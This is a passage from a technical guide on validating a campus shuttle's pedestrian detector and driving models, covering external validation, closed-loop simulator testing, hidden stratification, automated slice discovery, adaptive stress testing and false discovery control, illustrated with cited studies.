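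In another scenario, a large wall blocked the road. In four of five cases, it had a full-size picture of a road on it. The models' combined scores fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo followed the printed road and identified a vehicle in the picture. TransFuser++ also failed, although its lidar measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it. The picture can't fully explain these results, because a score of zero implies that the models also failed at the one wall without a road on it. The matching ordinary route had no obstacle, so comparing the two routes measures the effect of adding a wall. To measure the effect of the picture, a tester would compare a printed wall with a blank one in the same place.

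Other pairs involved much smaller changes and exposed shortcuts. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at a standard construction site and 0 when the cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing. The 100 pairs cover 17 classes, or about six per class, so these results show that a failure exists but not how common it is. Altered stop signs raised SimLingo's rate of stop violations from 6% to 33%, but SimLingo had recognised the signs, and the scoring rules counted stopping too far from the line as a violation.

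Gerstenecker and colleagues call CARLA only partly realistic, and consider robustness in the simulator necessary but not sufficient for robustness outside it. Calling it necessary is reasonable for models that learned to drive in CARLA, but a detector trained on real photographs might fail there just because the streets look artificial. The shuttle team should therefore run its detector on unaltered simulated scenes first and measure every change from that baseline.

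### Choosing what to test with a real camera

Failures found in altered images or simulated scenes need to be confirmed with the real camera, but a team can usually run only some of those tests. Wei and colleagues examined whether synthetic corruptions can help choose which ones to run. For each of 44 image classifiers, they ranked the images it classified correctly by the average probability it assigned to the correct label under 18 synthetic corruptions. They then compared this ranking with the classifier's errors on photographs of the same images, taken from a screen or from prints.

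In mild conditions, the fifth of the images ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. Choosing a fifth by the classifier's confidence on the clean image would have found 58% and 36%, and choosing at random would have found 20%. In the most extreme print conditions, the ranking was barely better than chance. The shuttle team would therefore do better to use the hazard analysis, rather than this ranking, to choose its physical tests for heavy rain on an unlit road.

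## Testing on independent data and with the model in control

A supplier can run most of the tests described so far on its own recordings. To find out how the shuttle's detector will do on a campus that isn't in those recordings, the supplier needs external validation on data that other people collected. It also needs closed-loop tests, in which the model drives, because recordings of a human driver can't show where the shuttle will end up when its own software steers.

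### A pneumonia model in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that learned to recognise hospitals. The researchers trained the same neural network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested each version on new patients from its own source and on X-rays from elsewhere, including Indiana University's hospital network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

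| Trained on | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The highest score in the table is the most misleading. When the researchers scored the jointly trained model on each hospital separately, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. As a result, 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20.1% of those without it. A rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, counting ties as half, therefore gets:

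*AUC = 1/2 + (0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.857*

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set. They also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals.

To test whether the unequal pneumonia rates mattered, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on the Indiana data as on its own test set. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the model scored higher on its own test set but not on the Indiana data.

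The study also shows how hard it is to set up a good external test. Only 39 of Indiana's 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the NIH model's AUC there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so the lack of a significant drop is weak evidence that the model performs as well there. People labelled Indiana's X-rays from the written reports, while software labelled the others, so some of the differences may reflect disagreement about what counts as pneumonia. For their screening figures, the researchers reset the alarm threshold on each test set to catch 95% of cases, which a hospital can't do until it has labelled cases of its own. A model can keep its AUC at a new site and still raise far too many or too few alarms there, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

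### Pedestrian detectors in other cities

Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, ran a similar test on pedestrian detectors for cars. They compared versions trained on Caltech, a dataset from Los Angeles, with versions trained on CityPersons, a dataset from 27 cities in and around Germany. The table gives miss rates on the same Caltech test images, averaged over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. The test excludes pedestrians who appear very small or are mostly hidden.

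| Detector | Design | Trained on Caltech | Trained on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | For pedestrians | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| CSP | For pedestrians | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| ALFNet | For pedestrians | 6.1% | 17.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| FRCNN, adapted | For pedestrians | 8.7% | 21.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| FRCNN, plain | General | 12.2% | 17.6% |

Both columns use the same test images, so harder images can't explain the increases. Cascade R-CNN came fourth among the detectors trained on Caltech and first among those trained on CityPersons. The two versions of FRCNN differ only in adjustments for pedestrian datasets, which makes them the cleanest comparison. Those adjustments improved results when the training data came from Caltech but worsened them otherwise. Hasan and colleagues conclude that researchers had fitted the detectors' designs to the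 popular benchmarks, a form of overfitting that more careful training wouldn't remove.

The reverse test, training on Caltech and testing on CityPersons, complicates that conclusion. Every detector missed at least 36.5% of pedestrians, and the adapted FRCNN did better than the plain one. Caltech has only 1,273 different people, which may be too few for a detector of any design to generalize well. Varied training data can also help more than training on the same dataset used for testing. Cascade R-CNN trained on Wider Pedestrian, a large collection of street and surveillance images, missed 3.2% of pedestrians on Caltech, fewer than any detector in the table that had trained on Caltech itself. These detectors are old, but the test is easy to repeat with current ones.

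### How much accuracy a new site costs

Recent medical reviews mostly find that models do worse at new sites, though the size of the drop varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six models with both internal and external results, and all six did somewhat worse on the external data. The largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients the model correctly clears. One fracture detector trained on younger patients lost much of its specificity on older ones. Six models is a small sample, but a larger review cited in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also found that most models did worse on external data. Almost a quarter of the studies in that review reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

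Some models score about as well on external data as they did internally. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, found three external tests, in which AUCs went from 0.864 to 0.931, from 0.885 to 0.880 and from 0.849 to 0.861. The first gain may reflect a different mix of patients. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a brain-scan model's accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, while the AUC of a model that analyses voices fell from 0.98 to 0.78. These results vary too much for anyone to estimate a model's score at a new site by subtracting a standard amount from the supplier's internal score.

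Newer data from the same institution can also test whether a model generalizes. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the set that the training data came from, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a set that ran to January 2022.

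Most developers never measure how much performance their models lose on independent data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that 40 of 213 studies included external validation. Most of the 40 used another public benchmark, sometimes just a later edition of the one they had trained on. Few tested on data collected at several independent hospitals.

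### Choosing the sites and guarding the data

The university should choose more than one test site, and the sites should differ from the supplier's data in the ways its own campus does, such as street layout, lighting and winter clothing. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the standard domain generalization benchmarks for defining success on a single unseen source of data, where a good result may be luck.

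If both the campus and the camera are new, a higher miss rate could be due to either. For part of the recording, the team can mount the supplier's usual camera next to the new one. Both then film the same pedestrians, so the difference between their miss rates shows the effect of the camera.

Labellers should work from written rules without seeing the detector's boxes, because someone who only corrects boxes will tend to overlook the people the detector missed. The supplier's labellers and the new ones should also label a few hundred of the same images. If they disagree on 3% of the pedestrians, a rise of two percentage points in the miss rate may come entirely from the labelling.

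The team then has to keep the supplier from tuning the model to the new site. If the supplier tries ten versions on the second campus and delivers the one that scores best there, results from that campus no longer count as external evidence, because they were used to choose the model. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue that a method for coping with new data is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose the final model. When they implemented ordinary training carefully and applied the same selection rules to every method, ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods on seven datasets.

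Choosing a model by its validation score is least reliable when there are few validation examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), researchers chose among corrected models this way. The validation scores were clearly higher than the final test results, and on one set of face photographs, relying on them led to the wrong setting. If a rare group has only two validation images, a search through many models can find one that gets both right by chance.

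It is safest if someone other than the developer holds the test images. The makers of EuroCity Persons, a pedestrian dataset from 12 countries, score submissions for its test set on their own server and limit how often researchers can submit. The university could do the same:

- The supplier delivers a frozen model, with its alarm threshold and image processing fixed.
- The university runs it, logs every attempt and returns only the result for each requirement.
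- If the supplier needs the failed images to fix a problem, the university releases those from one site and keeps another site sealed for the next version.

### Whether a leaderboard predicts performance elsewhere

All this is expensive, so it would help if an ordinary test score predicted the result. Sometimes it does. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data, such as rebuilt test sets, later satellite images and photographs from new wildlife cameras. In many of these comparisons, the models fell close to a straight line:

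*Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b*

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images. Changing a model's size, settings or training time mostly moved it along the line.

When models fall on such a line, a leaderboard ranks them correctly but understates their errors. With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0, a model that is 95% accurate on familiar data would be 87.5% accurate on new data, and a 99% model would be 94.8% accurate. The second model would still be better, but its error rate would rise about fivefold, from 1% to 5.2%.

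Miller and colleagues show mathematically how a line can arise. In their simplified model, the shift weakens the differences between classes, adds noise and moves the data in a random direction unrelated to anything the classifiers have learned. The argument fails if the shift affects a cue that some classifiers rely on and others don't. This may happen with Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals that differ in how they stain the tissue. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at a new one, so their scores at the familiar hospitals couldn't show which models would do well at the new one.

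*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports several datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. On those datasets, choosing models by their accuracy on familiar data would discard the ones that do best on new data.

An upward line can also hide a group of cases on which better models do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 chest X-ray models on four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, accuracy on familiar and new data had a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 images, the correlation was −0.60. This can happen even though the subset makes up 77% of the test images. Suppose replacing one model with another lowers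 accuracy from 80% to 79% on the subset but raises it from 60% to 80% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises from 75.4% to 79.2%.

Salaudeen and colleagues found the subset by searching for images that would make the correlation as low as possible, so a low correlation was expected. But they also checked the result on models they had not used in the search, and random subsets kept the upward trend. The practical meaning of the subset is less clear. A category of pleural disease (disease of the lining around the lungs) was only slightly more common in it (68% against 61% overall), so a hospital could hardly tell in advance which patients a better-scoring model would serve worse. The size of such subsets also varied a lot. In one collection of photographs and drawings, the largest subset with a clearly reversed trend was 6% of the test images.

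The university can reasonably use a leaderboard to draw up a shortlist, but not to choose between models a point apart or to estimate a miss rate. If the supplier has several older versions of its detector, running them on both campuses would show whether the supplier's test scores track performance on the new campus. Software that estimates accuracy from unlabelled images can't replace this check. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), such methods failed on datasets with strong misleading associations between the groups and the labels, which is where a warning would be most useful.

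### Errors that recorded drives can't contain

Even recordings from ten campuses come from a vehicle that the model didn't steer. In an open-loop test, software shows the model a recorded frame, scores its plan and moves on to the next recorded frame, whatever the plan was. If the plan points slightly too far left, the next frame still shows the road from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle goes slightly left, and the next image shows the road from there. A model that learned by imitating human drivers has seen few such views, because good drivers rarely drift off course, so its next plan is more likely to be wrong too.

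Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1 step in 1,000 and, in the worst case, gets every later step wrong as well. Over 100 steps, an open-loop test would find 0.1 wrong steps on average, while a closed-loop drive would contain nearly 5. Doubling the length of the drive would double the first figure but almost quadruple the second. Real models recover from many small errors, and only a closed-loop test can show how many.

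### A right-angle turn in three simulators

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured this gap on one of the most basic driving tasks, turning at a junction. They collected 269 left and right turns from three simulators, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. These simulators rebuild recorded drives and render what the cameras would see from wherever the model has taken the car. The human driver in each recording had made the turn. A model failed if it left the road, caused a collision, missed the turn, stalled or never reached the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light did not count as a failure.

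Models do much better on the same kind of task in NAVSIM, which is open-loop. Gao and colleagues took 2,406 recorded moments at which the driver was about to turn by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. The four released models with a NAVSIM turn score produced an acceptable plan in 86% to 95% of them, even though running a red light counted as a failure here. In about half of these moments the car was already turning, which made the task easier. In closed loop, the same four models passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator. The average across all six released models and the three simulators was 36%.

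| Model | AlpaSim (57 turns) | Odyssey (113 turns) | HUGSIM (99 turns, 8 starts each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4.3% | 9.2% | 57.1% |
| AutoVLA | 18.6% | 12.9% | 41.9% |
| DrivoR | 13.2% | 37.8% | 54.3% (home) |
| WA-JEPA | 8.9% | 33.3% | 68.1% (home) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66.0% (home) | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| garage | 54.2% (home) | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| Gao and colleagues' retrained model | 75.9% (home) | 56.4% | 46.6% |
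| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

"Home" marks a simulator on which a model's developers trained it or reported results. Each of the five models with a home passed its largest share of turns there. They averaged 64% at home and 36% on the other two simulators. Training could explain this gap, but WA-JEPA, DrivoR and garage were not trained on scenes from their home simulators. Their developers may have kept the versions that scored best there, much as a supplier might choose among ten detectors by their scores on the second campus. The simulators may also account for part of the gap, since UniAD has no home and still did far better on HUGSIM than elsewhere. For garage, the home advantage is small enough to be chance.

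Most of these failures have little to do with traffic. Only about a tenth of the failed turns ended in a collision with another vehicle. On Odyssey, four of the seven models drove 87% to 91% of straight stretches of similar length without trouble, though UniAD and AutoVLA struggled on those too.

An overall closed-loop score can also hide the problem. garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA's pass rate on turns is 17 percentage points higher. Most HUGSIM scenarios add scripted vehicles, some of which steer into the model's car, so the score mostly measures how well a model handles these vehicles. Teams that run closed-loop tests should therefore report results for each manoeuvre.

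### A few degrees at the junction

Gao and colleagues ran each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. Most models passed between 23% and 41% of the turns from some starts and failed them from others. Failures were hard to predict before the junction, because failing and passing runs looked much alike until the car entered it and their headings diverged.

To test whether heading errors caused failures, the researchers took turns that a model had passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry. Rotating it towards the inside of the turn made garage fail 3 of 17 turns and their own model fail 5 of 27. Rotating it towards the outside made WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44. Rotating each model's car the other way caused no failures, and shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. A small heading error can therefore be enough to fail a turn, but the direction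 that matters differs between models, so the experiment doesn't reveal a single shared flaw.

They also tried the opposite, correcting turns that had failed. They rotated each plan by the car's heading error relative to the human path, typically less than 2 degrees, before it reached the steering controller. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns. Rotating by the same angle in a random direction rescued only 3, so the benefit came from the direction of the correction, not just from disturbing the plan. Also correcting the car's sideways position rescued no additional turns. Neither correction could be used on a real road, where there is no human path to compare with.

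### Retraining one model to turn

The researchers then retrained the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The model was not designed for turns at junctions, and it passed 19% of them on AlpaSim. They left its vision encoder, the part that processes the camera images, unchanged and trained only the layers after it, which hold about 5% of the parameters. Training on recorded human drives raised the pass rate to 51%. They then let the model drive in AlpaSim, labelled the positions it reached with paths back to the human driver's line, and trained it on those examples too, which raised the pass rate to 76%.

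Scores also rose on simulators that were not used for training, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered scores by 9 to 15 percentage points on each simulator. Odyssey is not fully independent, though, because 68 of its 100 scenes come from drives that also supplied training data. The researchers found no measurable advantage on those scenes, but their test could have detected only a large one.

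Training directly on the diagnosed weakness worked less well. Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line at junctions and taught the model to recover. The model then completed 23 of 27 turns that included such a push, compared with 14 for a version trained for just as long without the new examples. On ordinary turns it did no better in any simulator, and its pass rate in HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower. A supplier who learns exactly which test a model failed can likewise raise its score on that test without improving its driving.

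### Whether the failures are failures of perception

The seven models are end-to-end driving models, so a missed turn doesn't show that the model misperceived the junction. Some of the evidence suggests other causes. The navigation command had little effect on WA-JEPA's plan at T-junctions, where switching it from left to right moved the end of the plan by less than one degree. DrivoR responded to the command mainly at low speed. When it was told that the car was travelling at 2 metres per second, it took 63 of the 110 turns it had missed and passed 33 of those 63. The openpilot model improved greatly with its vision encoder unchanged, which suggests that the encoder already supplied much of the information needed to turn. However, the researchers also gave the model a new input for the route.

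The cause of the heading errors is still unknown. A model might fail to detect that the car has rotated, or it might detect the rotation and correct too little. The steering controller also affects how well a model drives. When the researchers used a different kind of controller on 12 Odyssey turns that their model had driven cleanly, the model drove only 6 of them cleanly. The university should therefore test the shuttle with the controller it will use in service.

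The comparison with a human driver has limits too. Nobody drove the turns in the simulators, so the human row in the table is a replay of the recorded drive. The replay can't brake for vehicles that HUGSIM adds, and all its failures there are collisions with them. On Odyssey, the replayed car's corners sometimes crossed the edge of the mapped driving area by up to 0.78 metres, but that edge lies at least a metre inside the kerb. Some of the models' failures for leaving the road may be equally harmless. The replay's 100% on AlpaSim is hardly a test, because the simulator built each scene from the same recording. HUGSIM's 99 turns come from only 22 places, too few to separate most of the models.

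The shuttle has a separate pedestrian detector, which makes the cause of a failure easier to find. After a failed run in the simulator, the team can repeat it from the same start, replacing the detector's output with the true positions of all pedestrians. If the shuttle stops in time, the detector caused the failure. If it still doesn't, the planner or the controller needs work, as with the model in Fail2Drive that drove badly at closed roads even though it was given the position of every object.

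## Searching for failures that nobody listed

Every test described so far needs someone to name the condition, object or manoeuvre first. A hazard that nobody on the shuttle team thought of isn't on the written test list. To look for unlisted failures, the team can start from the detector's mistakes, or signs of mistakes, and check what they have in common.

### Groups hidden inside a label

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a classic case, a network that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the treatment tube that can serve as a shortcut. The radiologist then recorded which of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The AUC was 0.94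 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Because 80% of the cases had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for cases where one label covers several groups that differ visually and medically. Because nobody has marked the groups, the average score hides the model's poor performance on one of them.

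They tried three ways of finding such groups. The first is to label likely groups in advance, which works only for groups that someone thinks of. Labeling showed that a hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The second is to review the errors, as the radiologist did, but a rare group may produce too few errors for anyone to notice a pattern.

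The third is to let software form the groups. The researchers used k-means, a simple clustering method, to sort the test images by the network's internal features, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error one, so a person comparing them would probably have noticed the difference. The method did much worse on bone X-rays. Metal implants, which affected that network's performance, appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

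### Letting software group the errors

Researchers call the automated version slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a widely used tool that works in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A pretrained model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. It does the same for phrases, so a picture lies near phrases that describe it.
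2. **Slice.** A clustering program groups images that look alike and on which the tested model makes similar mistakes.
3. **Describe.** The tool finds the phrases closest to each group.

The second step gives each image a score for each slice *S*:

*score = P(S) × P(embedding | S) × [P(true label | S) × P(prediction | S)]^γ*

With γ = 0, the program groups images by appearance alone. A larger γ puts more weight on the type of mistake. For the shuttle, the program might return a group of 40 missed pedestrians, most of them under umbrellas, labeled "person holding an umbrella".

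To find out how often such tools work, researchers plant weaknesses and check whether the tools find them. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings in which a group was rare in training, a misleading cue correlated with the label, or part of a group had wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier tools, and gave the slice's exact name in 35% of settings.

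Results also depend on how realistic the images are. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested four tools. On artificial pictures of simple shapes, the tools found 43% to 88% of planted weaknesses. On photographs, they found 9% to 48%, even with looser criteria for success. The tools also did worse when a model had several weaknesses, partly because they merged separate weaknesses.

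Newer tools use vision-language models. *HiBug2* (2025) attaches descriptive tags to images and searches for combinations of tags that go with errors. The newest comparison, by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, includes it along with Domino, two older tools (GEORGE and Spotlight) and plain k-means. The measure is Precision@10. For each known weakness, the researchers take the tool's best-matching slice and count how many of its ten highest-ranked images belong to the weak group. These are the results for ordinary image classifiers, with 1 as a perfect score:

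| Tool | Birds on unusual backgrounds | Faces with unusual attributes | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | Digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| k-means | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Konforti and colleagues' own tool scored between 0.78 and 1.00. However, it works only on networks that predict named attributes, such as "dark wing", and then derive the answer from them, which few detectors do.

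Even these scores overstate how well the tools work, because someone who already knew the answer picked the best slice. The scores also vary with the data. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a perfect 1.00 for Domino on the same bird dataset. Konforti and colleagues drew their search images from the training data, where birds on unusual backgrounds are rare, which probably explains much of the difference. The shuttle's recordings will be more like this harder version, because the failures the team is looking for are rare there too. The tools' rankings also vary between studies. PlaneSpot did best in Plumb and colleagues' tests, but Spotlight usually beat it in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025).

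### Searching by hypothesis

Most of these tools were built for classifiers that give one answer per image. A pedestrian detector can find nine people in an image and miss the tenth, so a tool for detectors has to examine each object separately, as GH-ESD, developed by Zhang and colleagues at Apple, does. A language model lists situations in which the task is likely to be hard and adds patterns from descriptions of the actual images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each of these hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors are more common among the objects that fit it better.

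The researchers tested GH-ESD on weaknesses that experts had identified in real detectors. It produced 102 hypotheses, of which 74% matched a known weakness, and together they covered 90% of the known weaknesses. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% matched, and they covered 71%. A team can check 102 hypotheses by hand but could hardly check 3,666 combinations. However, the test was easier than real use because the researchers had replaced all other detector errors with correct answers. The language model that judged the matches had also helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses.

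Most of the success came from the language model's general knowledge. Its list of likely difficulties scored 0.62 on Precision@10 alone, patterns from the images scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73. The shuttle team could get much of the benefit with little effort by asking a language model to extend the written test list.

Researchers can train one model to find questions that a vision-language model gets wrong. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a questioner trained this way found 126 failures, against 109 for the best alternative. Another vision-language model judged the answers, so people should check a sample.

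Searching by image features can also miss some failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in image quality. If those differences cause errors, clustering the network's features may not reveal them. Recording the conditions of each image helps. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained classifiers to detect heart enlargement using data with very few side-view X-rays of patients who had the condition. Searching by image alone gave a Precision@10 of 0.62, while searching by metadata, which included the view, gave 0.91. But when they planted wrong labels instead, metadata alone scored 0.36, well below the 0.67 for images. The shuttle should log wiper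 setting, headlight status and light level with every frame, and the team should search for failures both with and without this metadata.

### Searching a simulator for the mildest failure

Slice discovery can find only failures that are already in the recordings. A simulator can produce new ones, but most random trials are uneventful drives. Adaptive stress testing directs the search towards the most likely failure. Engineers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing.

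The team first defines a failure, such as the shuttle touching a pedestrian, and the disturbances the search may use, such as lost lidar points or a change in the pedestrian's pace. It also assigns each disturbance a probability. At every time step, the search program picks a disturbance and the simulator moves forward. The program learns from each run which choices lead to a failure without using improbable disturbances. Among all runs that end in failure, it looks for the one with the highest value of:

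*likelihood of the run = p(d₁) × p(d₂) × … × p(d_T)*

where *d_t* is the disturbance at step *t*. Suppose light rain noise has a probability of 0.2 per step and a near-total loss of lidar points has a probability of 0.001. Five steps of light noise have a likelihood of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, and two steps of heavy loss have a likelihood of 0.000001. If both runs end in a collision, the longer one is 320 times as likely and deserves attention first.

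*How Do We Fail?* (2022) applies the method to a driving system's perception. In one scene, another car turned left while partly out of view. The method searched for the smallest loss of lidar points to rain that would cause a failure, and found one that made the car appear to be turning right, into the test vehicle's lane. The failures it found were more likely to occur than those found by random search. A competing method reached failures in fewer steps, but its disturbances were too severe to be realistic.

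The team may still learn nothing from the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search tends to find unavoidable collisions and to repeat the same type of failure. For example, the shuttle needs 10.5 metres to stop, so it will hit a pedestrian who steps out three metres ahead, however good the detector is. Corso and colleagues changed the scoring to include knowledge of driving, and the search then found more varied failures. The shuttle team could also use the rerun with the pedestrians' true positions to set aside failures that the detector didn't cause.

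The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities the team assigns. If the team underestimates how often spray blinds the lidar, the search will put that failure near the bottom of the list.

### Mining the logs of trial runs

Trial runs with a safety driver produce many hours of recordings from the actual route. Labelling all of them would cost too much, so the team needs to pick out moments when the detector probably made a mistake. An inexpensive way to find these moments is to look for disagreements between sensors and between successive frames.

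If the shuttle has a lidar as well as a camera, software can list every person-sized object that the lidar finds in the path and the camera's detector doesn't. It can also list camera detections where the lidar finds nothing at that distance. A separate program links detections over time and lists the gaps, as when a pedestrian has a box in one frame, no box in the next six and a box again after that. The detector probably missed the pedestrian in those six frames, since people don't disappear for half a second. At 20 km/h and ten frames a second, the shuttle travels more than three metres in that time.

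People then label a sample from each list, because the lidar may have mistaken a bush for a person. The team groups the confirmed misses the same way as other errors and adds any new condition to its written list.

Comparing sensors also allows a rough estimate of how many people both of them missed. Suppose that, after labelling, both sensors have found 900 people, the camera alone another 60 and the lidar alone another 40. If the sensors miss people independently, then:

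*missed by both ≈ camera only × lidar only / found by both = 60 × 40 / 900 ≈ 2.7*

But fog and heavy rain impair both sensors at once, so the true number could be much higher. Looking for gaps between frames also misses anyone the detector never finds. The team should therefore also label some random moments, including ones when nothing seemed wrong.

### Slices that look bad by chance

Suspicious groups need testing before they can be counted as weaknesses. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model did badly. They then tested each description on a new sample of matching photographs, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that type of object in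 general. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51% were correct. The share correct was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for groups from PlaneSpot and 35% for randomly chosen errors.

Descriptions that fitted most of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. Plumb and colleagues explain how this can happen. A model might recognise 90% of zebras standing near people. A tool that looks for errors returns only the other 10%, and the user concludes that the model always fails on zebras near people. To check a description, the team has to test the model on all matching images, including those it got right.

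Testing many slices also produces false alarms by chance. If the shuttle team tests 200 slices on which the detector has no real weakness, each at the 5% level, it should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. Suppose another 10 slices do have a real weakness, and the test catches 80% of them. The team would then expect a list of 18 slices, 10 of which are false alarms.

The remedy is to search for slices in one half of the data and confirm them in the other. If the team retests the 18 slices on fresh data with the same test, it can expect to keep 6.4 of the 8 real ones and 0.5 of the 10 false ones. It should split the data by recording, as for training and testing. It should report each slice's miss rate from the second half, because the rate from the first half was used to select the slice and is probably too high.

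A stricter rule for the first half also helps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which:

*p_(k) ≤ (k / m) × q*

It flags the *k* slices with the smallest p-values. With *q* = 0.10, at most 10% of the flagged slices should be false on average, although slices that overlap in complicated ways may need a stricter version. To flag exactly eight of 210 slices, the eighth-smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.0038.

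*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested this combination on audits of a language model, shuffling the errors so that any pattern found would be false. The procedure flagged at least one pattern in 5% to 7% of the shuffled audits, but only about 1.5% of the audits still had one after confirmation on the second half.

Automated searches without a confirmation step can be very unreliable. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used language models to search for behaviour patterns in text and image generators. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Setting aside half of the queries for a separate test reduced this to about the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer real patterns with the same total number of queries.

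### Retesting after a repair

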